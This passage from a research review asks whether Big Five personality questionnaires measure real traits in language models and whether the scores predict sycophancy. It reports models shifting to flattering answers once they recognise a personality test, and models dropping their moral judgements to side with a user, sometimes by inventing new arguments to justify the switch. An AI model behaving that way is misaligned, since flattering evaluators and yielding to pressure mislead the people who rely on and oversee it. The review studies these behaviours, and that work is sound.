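*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) averaged five runs to get each model's default scores. If a single run had a reliability of 0.67, an average of five would reach 0.91. Averaging over shuffled question orders works the same way. If the ratings of one question have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in PERSIST, their mean over 250 orders has a standard error of 0.3/√250, or about 0.02 points. The instability in PERSIST is therefore a serious problem for anyone who tests a model once, but a much smaller problem for a study that compares averages over many orders.

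Averaging repeated runs removes only the variation between them. Over a thousand runs, the ChatGPT of 2023 would still average about 4.5 on openness with lettered options and about 2.6 in the number-only format. Researchers can average over formats too, but then the precision depends on how many formats they try. Gupta and colleagues used six versions, three formats in two directions each, which give ChatGPT an average openness of 3.61 with a standard error of about 0.26.

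Training a model to follow instructions also makes its answers steadier. Developers do this to turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant. Gupta and colleagues could not use base models because they tended to add more questions to the questionnaire instead of answering it. In tests by Shu and colleagues, the base version of Llama 2 13B kept an average of 37 per cent of its answers across eight trivial changes of format, while the chat version kept 77 per cent. Part of that gap arose because the base model sometimes gave no valid answer. For the 7B versions, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent, though the base version was clearly steadier under one of the eight changes. Han and colleagues also found less variation in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

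A deployed assistant may still get a different score from the model it runs on. Yu and colleagues told models to answer as if they were in a particular setting, such as a restaurant or a workplace. GPT-4o mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points on a scale from 12 to 60. When the same model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several settings. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) reports that conversation alone can also shift a model's measured traits. Researchers who pressure a model to test how easily it is manipulated may therefore change the personality score they are using to predict the result.

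## Do the scores measure a trait or a way of answering questionnaires?

When a model plays an assigned character, its questionnaire scores usually describe that character fairly well. Scores are much harder to interpret when no character is assigned. Models differ in how they use a rating scale, whatever the statements are about, and many shift towards answers that make them look good when they can tell they are taking a personality test. Repeating the test doesn't reveal either problem.

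### The case that the tests work

Serapio-García and colleagues made the fullest case that personality tests can work on models. They created 1,250 simulated respondents from each of their 18 models by combining the 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer options. Each respondent kept the same combination across all questionnaires, so its scores on different tests could be compared.

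Scales for the same trait on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI had to correlate strongly. The gap between their average correlation and the average for scales of different traits also had to be at least 0.40, because a test that gives similar scores for every trait does not measure five separate traits. In Google's Flan-PaLM 540B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, matching scales correlated at 0.90 on average, with gaps of 0.51 and 0.48. Only five of the 18 models had a gap of 0.40 or more. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, matching scales correlated at 0.84, but scales for different traits correlated at about 0.56, a gap of only 0.28. The six base models failed the first requirement, with matching scales correlating at 0.05 or less.

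In the larger instruction-tuned models, the scores also correlated with scores on other questionnaires much as they do in people. For example, higher agreeableness scores went with lower self-reported aggression, and Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with its scores for valuing achievement.

These checks compare questionnaires only with one another, so Serapio-García and colleagues also tested whether the scores matched text that the models wrote. Their prompts set a trait to one of nine levels, using 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Four models wrote social media posts under 2,250 such prompts, and a separate program estimated the writer's personality from the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people.

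The two figures are not closely comparable. The prompts asked for levels of each trait from extremely low to extremely high, a much wider range than people naturally show, and a wider range raises a correlation. The same prompt also shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. Suppose the instructed level of a trait correlates at 0.90 with the questionnaire score and at 0.75 with the posts. Even if nothing else connects the score and the posts, they will correlate at 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.68. A model could therefore produce the observed result just by following the same instruction in both tasks.

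That finding is still useful to a company that wants to give its assistant a character. It is evidence of how well a model can portray a trait, and *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the peer-reviewed version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes models as mimicking human traits. A model that portrays a trait in writing may not show it in other behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues also assigned personas to models, and the Big Five scales had average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86, about as high as in people, but the scores correlated with behaviour on their four tasks at only 0.06 to 0.07.

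### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) checked whether the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B contradict themselves on the reversed items of a 50-item Big Five inventory. They flipped the ratings on the reversed items, then subtracted the average of those flipped ratings from the average rating on the ordinary items. Consistent answers give a difference near 0, while answering 5 to everything gives 5 − 1 = 4.

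The average difference among about a million people was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had differences of about 1.5, which would be very unusual in a person. GPT-4's difference was 0.6, higher than 89 per cent of people's but within the ordinary human range.

Three models are too few to show how much this bias affects comparisons between models. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models in April and May 2026. Ten were commercial, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

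Their method splits a model's answers into a trait, θ, and a bias, b, towards one end of the scale. On a five-point scale, the average rating before reverse scoring is θ + b for ordinary items and 6 − θ + b for reversed items. A model with a neuroticism of 4 and a bias of 0.5 would rate statements about worrying at 4.5 and statements about staying calm at 2.5.

If models differ mainly in the trait, those with a high average on ordinary items will have a low average on reversed ones. If they differ mainly in bias, the two averages will rise and fall together. Leaving random noise aside, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

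(1 + r)/2,

where r is the correlation between the two averages. For neuroticism, r was −0.82 among 20,993 people, so bias accounted for 9 per cent of the variation. Among the models r was 0.68, which gives 84 per cent. Across all five traits, the bias share was 9 to 16 per cent in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models. Five models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out lowers the models' range only to about 78 to 87 per cent.

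Sühr and colleagues suggested that models learn to agree because the people who rate their answers during training prefer agreement. Meyer and colleagues doubt this because some of their models tended to disagree. The bias also did not come from trouble with the word "not", since removing the negated items changed little.

The 81 to 90 per cent refers to the raw ratings, and the final scores can be much less biased. If a share q of a scale's items is reversed, the final score is

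θ + (1 − 2q)b.

The IPIP-NEO reverses 27 of its 60 neuroticism items, so only a tenth of the bias remains in the score. The BFI-44 reverses two of its ten openness items, so six tenths remain. If models answer both inventories in the same way, the shares that Meyer and colleagues found imply that bias would account for about 5 per cent of the differences between models in the IPIP-NEO neuroticism score and about 70 per cent in the BFI-44 openness score. A balanced inventory is therefore better for comparing models.

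Removing the bias may leave little to measure. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. On scales where nearly all the items ran in one direction, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. On scales that balanced ordinary and reversed items, the models' average correlation between items fell to about zero, while people's answers remained consistent with one another.

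These results may overstate the problem for the strongest models. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open-weight ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their bias was no larger than a typical person's. But ten models are too few to show whether the remaining differences between them reflect a trait.

Response bias could also explain why Shao and colleagues could identify a model from its questionnaire answers. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire, and a stable tendency to choose high numbers identifies a model just as a stable trait would. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have measured a personality, and they call the validity of such tests for models provisional.

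### Five traits or fewer

Even consistent answers would not show that a model has the same five traits as people. In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues had their three models answer the 60-item BFI-2 while playing 100 characters, each described by a few everyday remarks such as "I love to hike". They then looked for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together across the characters. People's answers form five groups that match the five traits. No model's answers formed these groups, although GPT-4's scales had an average alpha of at least 0.90, compared with 0.87 for people.

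The difference between GPT-4 and people was partly one of degree, because a five-trait model fit neither set of answers well. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual pass mark, GPT-4's answers scored 0.58 at best, and people's answers to a similar questionnaire scored 0.71.

In *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025) tested GPT-4 on the adjectives from which psychologists derive trait theories. They had it write 310 biographies with occupations, hobbies and personality facts, then play each person and rate itself on 1,710 adjectives. When they extracted five factors, two were highly consistent and resembled introversion and dishonesty, but the other three had alphas of 0.15 or below. They needed seven factors to recover rough counterparts of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism.

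By contrast, in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people with varied Big Five profiles and found a more distinct structure in its answers than in people's. The results probably differ because the prompts supplied different information. A liking for hiking leaves most of a personality unspecified, whereas a trait profile indicates which answers belong together. A model given such a profile can then separate the five traits more clearly than real people do, because their answers are less consistent.

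Those three experiments compare characters played by one model. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared 244 models from 49 families. They first judged whether the statements in five inventories made sense for a model. The statements did not make sense as originally worded, but adapted versions could. They then gave all the models the most suitable inventory. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, making them effectively one trait.

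Such scores would be of little use to a buyer trying to choose a trustworthy model. If the scores for four traits measure the same thing, an apparent link between agreeableness and susceptibility could just as well be a link between conscientiousness and susceptibility. What the four scores share may be a general tendency to give good-sounding answers, though the correlations alone don't prove it. Contreras found something similar with items written for models. One of the five resulting scales was a broad "good assistant" factor that drew on 11 of the 12 qualities the items were meant to cover.

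### Flattering answers

People often describe themselves as better than they are, particularly when they know that someone is assessing them. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested models for the same tendency by changing how many questions they asked at once. They used a 100-item Big Five inventory and started a new conversation for each batch. These were GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale:

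| | One question at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved in the direction people generally consider better. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the top eighth. All eight models compared shifted the same way when the batch grew from one question to ten, by between 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 and 1.06 for GPT-4.

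Longer batches of questions give a model more clues that it is taking a personality test. When shown five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified their source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 45 per cent of the time, and its answers also shifted less. A batch differs from a single question in other ways, such as letting a model match later answers to earlier ones. But when Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and asked it a single question, the effect was roughly the same as asking five questions together. This is good evidence that recognising the test matters.

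Agreement bias can't account for the whole shift. When every item was reversed, GPT-4's average shift fell only from about 0.8 points to 0.4. Balancing a questionnaire does not remove the rest, because a respondent who wants to look calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", just as a calm person would. The method of Meyer and colleagues therefore counts flattering answers as part of the trait.

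Asking one question at a time, as Han and colleagues did for their default scores, probably reduces this distortion, but the scores are then not comparable with those from a test that shows the whole questionnaire at once. Salecha and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may recognise a questionnaire from fewer questions.

### Comparing the scores with what other people see

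Psychologists often check people's self-descriptions against the impressions of others. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with 500 GPT-4o chatbots designed with different personalities and 500 people who talked with them. The chatbots' scores on different questionnaires agreed well, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation between their scores and the personality that users perceived was 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.50 for the other four traits.

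Part of the gap may come from noise in the users' ratings, since each reflects one person's impression after a short conversation. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.40 and the questionnaires 0.85, even a perfect relationship would produce a measured correlation of only √(0.40 × 0.85), or 0.58. The result is therefore a weaker objection to the questionnaires than it first appears, particularly for agreeableness. It also concerns assigned personas, which should be the easiest case.

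Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared the default scores of 17 models with what the models did. They used questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality instead of the Big Five, and the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and several sizes of Gemma 3. Each questionnaire had a matching practical task:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes.
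- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users whose profiles differed only in race. The measure was how much better off the areas recommended to white users were than those recommended to Black users.
- For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice supported.

The questionnaires passed the check that compares tests with one another. For example, models with higher racism scores also had higher sexism scores, as is true of people. But none of the questionnaires' scores matched the models' behaviour in the corresponding task. Some of the correlations for sexism and racism were negative, meaning that models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in what they wrote or recommended.

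One likely reason is that developers train models to reject openly prejudiced statements, which improves their questionnaire answers without necessarily changing the adjectives they use in a letter. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so Jung and colleagues could easily have missed a modest positive link. Even so, their results show that agreement between questionnaires is poor evidence that any of them predicts behaviour. Much of the case for Big Five tests relies on that kind of agreement.

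### Could a model be reciting a profile?

The standard inventories are widely available online, often with their scoring keys, so models' training data almost certainly includes them. A model might have memorised particular items, or it might have learned more generally what questions personality tests contain and how a likeable respondent answers them. Newer models may also have learned from papers that report the scores of older chatbots.

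Rewording the items is a good test of whether models answer from memory of the exact sentences. Salecha and colleagues found that answers shifted towards the flattering about as much with paraphrased items as with the originals. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 rephrase their items, partly so that the exact wording could not be in the training data, and most answers remained acceptably consistent. Memory of exact sentences therefore seems to explain little.

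Even when items are paraphrased, a model can use more general knowledge of the tests to associate an unfamiliar sentence about worrying with neuroticism and answer accordingly. Meyer and colleagues found larger biases on risk questionnaires and tasks than on personality items, averaging 0.51 and 0.30 on a common scale. They suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests. On that view, some of the apparent consistency on Big Five items comes from familiarity with the test.

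In 2023, ChatGPT's openness score changed by almost two points when the answer format changed. If the model were reciting a profile from its training data, the score should have been stable. Tests written for models, such as TRAIT in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), don't rely only on the familiar inventories, but their new items also enter training data once they are published.

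### Three readings of a score

A high agreeableness score could reflect a disposition of the model, meaning a tendency that also shows in its other behaviour. It could be a description of the character the model is playing, or it could be an artefact of the answer format. These readings lead to different predictions:

| What the researcher does | Disposition | Character | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
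| Reverses the meaning of a statement | The rating flips | The rating flips | The rating stays much the same |
| Assigns a different character | The score changes little | The score follows the character | The score changes little |
| Observes an unrelated task | Behaviour goes with the score | Behaviour goes with the score only where the character makes clear what to do | Behaviour does not go with the score |

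The answer format explains much of the variation in default ratings, especially among smaller open-weight models. It cannot explain the results with assigned personas, where scores follow the instructions closely and the models' writing changes too. Those results support the view that the scores measure a trait, as do the unusually tidy trait profiles that Wang and colleagues got from GPT-4.

A model's default score would be evidence of a trait if it stayed the same across formats and predicted behaviour in tasks other than questionnaires. So far, the strongest sign that models have lasting tendencies is that some fail to play the characters they are assigned. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, told six models that they had low agreeableness and gave each a 50-item inventory 100 times. GPT-4o mini scored 1.21 out of 5, close to the minimum,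 but Claude 3 Haiku scored 3.39. Four of the six, including Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2, mostly refused to give the disagreeable answer to the item "Insult people", while GPT-4o mini gave it in 99 of 100 runs.

Mercer and colleagues saw a similar limit when all 310 of GPT-4's characters gave identical ratings to "homicidal", "sadistic" and five other adjectives. They attribute this to safety training. Such limits are real differences in how models respond to an instruction, but averaging ten agreeableness items mostly hides them. Kao and Volkova also found resistance unrelated to safety. When told to have low openness, three of the models almost never denied being quick to understand things.

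A disposition is also harder to distinguish from a character in a model than in a person. Developers train a model to behave as a helpful assistant, and its default score may describe that character rather than the model's own disposition. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that training shifted scores towards desirable traits, which could reflect either a changed disposition or a trained character. The distinction matters for manipulation because a user can ask the model to play someone else, and the assistant's score may not describe how that new character behaves.

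## Do a model's own scores predict whether it gives in to a user?

Within a single model, Big Five scores do not predict how often the model drops its answer when a user disagrees. It is still unclear whether the scores can rank different models by sycophancy, because the direct tests have compared only about a dozen models. The main evidence comes from two studies that share some researchers: Han and colleagues (2025) and a follow-up by Kocielnik and colleagues (June 2026).

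Both studies measured sycophancy as the share of moral dilemmas on which a model switches to the user's side. The task is based on Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments, in which volunteers judged the lengths of lines after hearing other people give a plainly wrong answer.

### Links in both directions

Han and colleagues tested 12 instruction-tuned models from 2023 to 2025. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model took the BFI-44 and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which is the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Besides sycophancy, the researchers measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations, overconfidence in factual answers, and how much the model's confidence changed when it saw its own answer again.

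Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction that research on people suggests. The breakdown by trait implies that about 84 of 350 links were significant (nearly every combination of model, trait and behaviour was tested once), and that 44 of the 84 ran in the expected direction. If the directions were random, 42 would do so on average.

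Still, if no trait were related to any behaviour, only about 18 of the 350 tests would pass the 5 per cent threshold, far fewer than the 84 that did. Some links may be real but specific to one model. Others may be false positives, because each model's scores came from only 27 runs, and runs that share a prompt or a temperature resemble one another.

Agreeableness did best, with 12 of its 16 significant links in the expected direction. If each link's direction were random, a given trait would do at least this well about 4 per cent of the time, but at least one of the study's six traits would do so about 20 per cent of the time.

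A later version of the paper gives sycophancy results for groups of models. Each figure below is the change in the switching rate, apparently in percentage points, associated with one extra point on the trait. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Trait | Expected from people | All 12 models | Six small models | Six large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Less switching | −4.70* | −4.34 | −1.80 |
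| Conscientiousness | Unclear | −6.42* | −9.54* | −1.16 |
| Extraversion | More switching | 1.13 | 1.35 | −0.24 |
| Agreeableness | More switching | 0.91 | −10.46* | 6.61* |
| Neuroticism | More switching | −5.41* | −6.55* | 2.64 |

Higher agreeableness went with less switching among the small models and more switching among the large ones. Both links were significant, but they nearly cancel out when the groups are combined. Each group had only six models, so something other than size may explain the difference. The researchers describe adjusting for temperature and prompt but not for the model itself, so these figures probably mix differences between models with differences between settings.

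The expected directions are also weakly supported for sycophancy. Several of the human studies behind them are about job interviews, where candidates flatter the interviewer or pretend to agree in order to get something. Yielding to a stranger's view of a moral dilemma is different, so a model that doesn't follow the human pattern isn't necessarily less consistent than a person.

### Training makes the scores steadier

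Noisy scores could explain weak links between personality scores and sycophancy, and base models give noisy scores. Han and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models' scores varied significantly less for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation, but not for agreeableness, the trait of most interest for sycophancy.

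The size of the reduction is unclear, because the paper gives two sets of figures. The introduction gives 40 per cent for the Big Five and 45 per cent for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60 to 66 per cent. Both sets appear in the first version (September 2025) and the later one. In a summary written for the paper's presentation at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Han and colleagues give no figure and claim only that training makes a model's self-description more stable.

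Training also made the scores more flattering. Each extra standard deviation of openness multiplied the odds that a set of scores came from a trained model by about 4.4, and each standard deviation of agreeableness by about 2.1. Higher neuroticism cut the odds to less than a third. The trained models' scores also correlated with one another more like people's do. For example, self-regulation fell as neuroticism rose, which the base models did not reliably show.

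The comparison shows that training makes a model's self-description more consistent. It can't show whether training also makes that description match the model's behaviour more closely, because the base models did not take the behavioural tests.

### Telling a model to be agreeable

Han and colleagues also told the 12 trained models to play an agreeable character and repeated the questionnaires and the dilemmas. Unusually, they estimated how well a score predicted whether the model had the persona, rather than how much the persona raised the score.

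Agreeableness scores strongly predicted whether the persona was present. The coefficient was 3.95, so each extra standard deviation of agreeableness multiplied the odds by e^3.95, or about 52. The switching rate had almost no predictive value, with a coefficient of 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

Those figures come from the first version of the paper. The later version reports results separately for three wordings of the instruction. The coefficients ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness scores and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy, and at least one of the sycophancy coefficients was statistically significant. A coefficient of 0.32 multiplies the odds of sycophancy by about 1.4. The persona therefore did have an effect on sycophancy, but it was weak and inconsistent. Some other experiments have found that agreeable personas give in clearly more often.

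The large effect on the questionnaire is also less impressive than it looks, because a model can choose the right rating by matching words of similar meaning. The instruction described the character with words such as "supportive" and "compassionate", and one of the agreeableness items is "is helpful and unselfish with others". A model can't choose its response to a moral dilemma this way, because a compassionate character might either go along with the user or stick to an answer that protects someone in the story.

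### Asking about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that the Big Five were too broad to predict one behaviour. They compared the BFI-44 with questions about a specific act, based on the theory of planned behaviour. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on four tasks.

For sycophancy, the questions were about two opposite policies: using independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. The models rated statements such as "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently" from 1 to 7. Other statements covered the model's attitude to the policy, its ability to follow it, and whether anyone expected it to. The researchers described this expectation as coming "from outside myself", since a model has no family or friends whose approval could matter.

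As in Han and colleagues' study, each model answered under 27 settings, each a combination of system prompt, temperature and random seed (a number that fixes the chance element in the choice of words). In one arrangement the task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation. In the other it took place in a separate conversation, where the model could not see its earlier ratings. These were the average correlations between the ratings and the behaviour:

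| Behaviour | Rating used | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty about confidence | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Unbiased word associations | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing in either arrangement. Even the most predictive trait for each task correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07. Agreeableness and sycophancy in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.06 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.21).

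Kocielnik and colleagues describe the 0.47 correlation for sycophancy as human-level. It equals the average correlation between intentions and behaviour in people, but that average comes from comparing people with different intentions, whereas the figure for models comes mostly from comparing one model's ratings of two opposite policies.

For each rating, the researchers scored how closely the model's behaviour matched the policy being rated. Suppose that in all 27 settings a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6 and its intention to defer at 4. It never switches after the questions about independence, a 100 per cent match, and switches 43 per cent of the time after the questions about deferring, a 43 per cent match. The 54 results form two points on a graph, so the correlation is 1, even though neither rating changed between settings.

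Kocielnik and colleagues checked for this by subtracting one policy's results from the other's within each setting. If intentions predicted behaviour, a larger gap in intentions would go with a larger gap in switching, but the correlation across 297 pairs was −0.02. Even in the same conversation, answers to the intention questions reflected which policy the models favoured overall but did not predict which runs would be more sycophantic.

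The choice of question also helped. Ratings of outside expectations correlated with behaviour at only 0.19, although the researchers name them as the best match for sycophancy in theory and one would have expected beforehand that they would matter most.

### The questionnaire changes the behaviour

A language model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore argue that a list of ratings in favour of independent judgement acts like a weak instruction to judge independently. Once the ratings are out of sight, the effect disappears. The average switching rates fit this account:

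| What preceded the dilemmas in the conversation | Answers switched |
|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain | 43% |
| The Big Five inventory | 17% |
| Questions about independent judgement | 0% |

Most surprisingly, the models switched less than a third as often after completing the Big Five inventory, which mentions neither users nor dilemmas. Even after answering questions about deferring to the user, they switched slightly less often than with no questionnaire. Part of the effect may come from answering any questions about oneself, perhaps because they make the model's character a subject of the conversation.

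The models' behaviour changed much more between the two arrangements than their ratings did. The sycophancy ratings from the two arrangements correlated at 0.59, but the switching rates at only −0.02. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 changed most. They hardly ever switched after the questions about independence, but switched on most dilemmas when there was no questionnaire.

A comparison of the four tasks gives this account modest support. Moving from questions about one policy to questions about its opposite changed sycophantic behaviour by an average of 7.5 standard deviations, but changed the ratings by only 0.9. For word associations, the behaviour changed by 0.7 and the ratings by 3.0. Across all four tasks, the less the behaviour changed relative to the ratings, the more strongly the two correlated, whether positively or negatively, in separate conversations. With only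 four tasks, this exact ordering would occur by chance one time in 24.

The experiment does not separate the effect of reading the questions from the effect of having answered them. A researcher could separate them by leaving the questions in the conversation and replacing the model's ratings with different ones. If the switching rate followed the new ratings, the model would be matching its behaviour to the answers in the conversation. If it did not, the topic of the questions would be enough to produce the effect.

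Either way, an auditor who gave these 11 models a Big Five inventory and then the dilemmas in the same conversation would record 17 per cent switching, compared with 55 per cent without the inventory. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend giving the two tests in separate conversations.

### The links that survived

In separate conversations, honesty was the only behaviour that the matching ratings still predicted well and in the right direction. The models answered factual questions, rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and then rated it again after seeing their answer. These confidence ratings correlated at 0.53 with the models' attitude to reporting confidence accurately, down from 0.67.

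The correlations behind that average varied widely between models. In separate conversations, the correlation was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B. For seven of the other models it was 0.15 or lower. A developer would therefore have to test whether the link holds for a new model, which would require the behavioural measurements that the questionnaire was meant to replace.

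The word-association results show that a model's scores can remain linked to its behavior and still be misleading. Models reported a strong intention to sort words without bias, but kept producing stereotyped pairs whether or not they had just answered the questions. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changes what models say about bias more than it changes their associations.

Across all tasks, two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The other nine were near zero or below, including Qwen3 235B, which fell from 0.72 to −0.14 despite its strong result for honesty.

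These averages do not show that either model's intentions predict its sycophancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, intention and sycophancy correlated at only 0.18 even when measured in the same conversation, whereas its honesty correlations were close to 0.90. Models from the same company do not seem to be equally consistent either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released before Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged −0.53 in the same conversation.

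Kocielnik and colleagues then tried to give each model a more stable identity by using 30 short character descriptions, including a hobbyist potter and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The ratings became more consistent from one conversation to another but did not predict behaviour any better. In separate conversations, the correlation between intention and sycophancy was 0.09, and the honesty correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The nine models that had shown no positive link still showed none.

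This is weak evidence about agreeable and disagreeable characters, because the descriptions hardly varied in agreeableness. The researchers picked them to differ as much as possible in wording, and most consist of an occupation or an interest. The typical spread of a model's agreeableness scores rose only from 0.13 to 0.16 points on the five-point scale, while the spread for openness rose from 0.21 to 0.36.

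### Why these results do not settle how models rank

The near-zero Big Five correlations come from comparing a model with itself under slightly different settings, where most of the variation in scores is noise. When Kocielnik and colleagues ran the same settings in both arrangements, a model's agreeableness scores correlated at only 0.07 between the two.

With a reliability of 0.07, a true correlation of 0.40 would show up as about 0.40 × √0.07, or 0.11, even if the researchers could measure sycophancy without noise. A result near zero in separate conversations could therefore mean that a trait is useless as a predictor or that it is moderately useful. The result from the same conversation is somewhat more informative, because the model's ratings, noise included, were in its context, and small differences in them had no detectable effect on its switching.

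Kocielnik and colleagues reject noise as an explanation because the Big Five scales had alphas about as high as in people. This is true of the runs with characters, but across the plain settings the average alpha was 0.61 for agreeableness and 0.24 for extraversion, partly because GPT-4o mini gave almost the same answers every time. Even with characters, a model's agreeableness scores from the two arrangements correlated at only 0.17.

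Differences between models were much more stable. The 11 models kept nearly the same order on each trait from one setting to the next, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 to 0.96.

The same data include a direct test of whether that order predicts sycophancy. The standardised slope between a model's average agreeableness and its average switching rate was −0.27, so the more agreeable models gave in less, if anything. The 95 per cent confidence interval, −0.92 to 0.38, is consistent with a strong link in that direction or a moderate one in the other. For neuroticism, the slope was −0.02, with an even wider interval.

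These averages also come from conversations where the inventory came before the dilemmas. The inventory lowered the switching rate, perhaps more for some models than for others, so the models could rank differently in ordinary use. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could help people choose between models, but their sycophancy results don't support using Big Five scores that way.

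A much larger set of models would be needed to find a link of the size that is typical in people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation r at the 5 per cent level, a study needs about

n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

models, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. That comes to 47 models for a correlation of 0.40 and 194 for a correlation of 0.20. With 11 models, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 is about 9 per cent.

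Zierahn and colleagues gave a personality inventory to 244 models, so a study of that size is feasible, but the models' scores hardly differed. A stable ranking of models could also reflect the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured. However, only a ninth of that bias remains in the BFI-44 agreeableness score, because four of the nine items are reverse-scored.

### Reasoning before answering

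Han and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study. A later replication, haliseker's *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, gave 52 moral dilemmas and the BFI-44 to two small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Both are versions of DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

No Big Five trait predicted sycophancy in either model. Agreeableness had correlations with sycophancy of −0.023 and −0.020 in the two models. The blog post calls this a precise replication, but the two numbers are so close partly by luck. With 27 settings per model, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.36.

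The model that scored higher on agreeableness gave in less often, the opposite of what the scores would suggest. The Llama version scored 3.55 and switched on 11.9 per cent of the dilemmas, while the Qwen version scored 3.31 and switched on 31.2 per cent. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

Whether a model switched its answer depended far more on the dilemma than on the model's score. The models switched every time on some dilemmas and never on others. They switched most on dilemmas they had answered inconsistently before the user expressed a view. On the dilemmas where they seldom switched, their first answers agreed 99.5 per cent of the time.

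In its written reasoning, the model also rarely mentioned deference, referring openly to the user's opinion in only 15 per cent of the switches. In 73 per cent, it gave a new ethical argument for the opposite answer, for instance by appealing to each person's right to life instead of the number of lives saved. haliseker interprets these new arguments as rationalised conformity.

Some of those switches may reflect inconsistency rather than conformity, because a model that has no stable answer to a dilemma could answer differently the second time without any pressure. None of the three studies describes a control in which the model answers the same dilemma twice without pressure. If a model switched on 12 per cent of dilemmas without pressure and 31 per cent with it, the user's opinion would account for only 19 percentage points. Inconsistency would account for the other 12, more than a third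 of the measured sycophancy, and could hide a link between personality scores and real deference.

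## Are models trained to have different personalities jailbroken at different rates?

Jailbreaks succeed at different rates against models trained on different personality data, but the training data probably explains the differences better than anything a questionnaire measures. The evidence comes from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the default personality test scores of many ordinary models with their attack success rates.

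### The Myers-Briggs experiment

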